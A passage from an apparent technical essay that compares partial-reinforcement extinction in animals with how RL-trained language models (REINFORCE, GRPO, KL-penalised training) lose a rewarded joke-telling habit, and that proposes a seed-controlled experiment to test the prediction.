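If selective withdrawal had pushed the joke rate below the reference rate, a KL penalty would bring it back up to that rate once reward was given freely. This could look like reinstatement, but giving every answer zero reward would have the same effect, whereas in animals the free food or shock itself brings the response back.

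#### Partial reinforcement

To predict the effect of partial reinforcement, suppose one assistant earns a point for every joke and another for a random quarter of its jokes, and both train until they joke 99% of the time. The baseline settles near 0.99 for the first and near 0.25 for the second. If all reward then stops, every answer gets an advantage of about −0.99 for the first assistant and −0.25 for the second. The updates cancel on average for both, and the only difference is that the second assistant's joke rate drifts about a quarter as much. Under selective withdrawal, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, so the two habits should fade at the same speed.

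Saturation matters only if both assistants get the same amount of training. The occasionally rewarded habit is then less saturated and fades sooner, as in the one-logit example for plain REINFORCE. Normalised GRPO doesn't reverse this. With groups of eight and jokes already near 100%, rewarding a quarter of them strengthens the habit at about 19% of the speed of full reward. A KL penalty widens the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference rate of 1%, full reward gives a joke rate of 99.6%, but an average reward of 0.25 per joke gives only 11%.

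The Rescorla-Wagner rule also fails to produce the usual animal result. With a learning rate of 0.2, an association that starts at 1 takes 11 unrewarded trials to fall to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.25 takes five.

Models that recognise situations can do better. If a response has earned food 95% of the time, a single unrewarded trial is 20 times as likely if the food has stopped for good as if nothing has changed. If the response has earned food only 25% of the time, an unrewarded trial is just 1.33 times as likely, and it takes 11 in a row to give evidence as strong. An animal that keeps responding until it has enough evidence of a change would therefore persist longer after partial reward.

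The prediction for policy gradients appears to be untested in language models. A researcher could test it by rewarding every joke in one copy of a model and a quarter of the jokes in another, training both to the same joke rate, then rewarding only summaries. If the occasionally rewarded jokes lasted longer across several random seeds, the one-logit account would be incomplete. The joke rates must match on each type of prompt as well as overall, because two models with the same average rate can differ in how many of their prompts are saturated.
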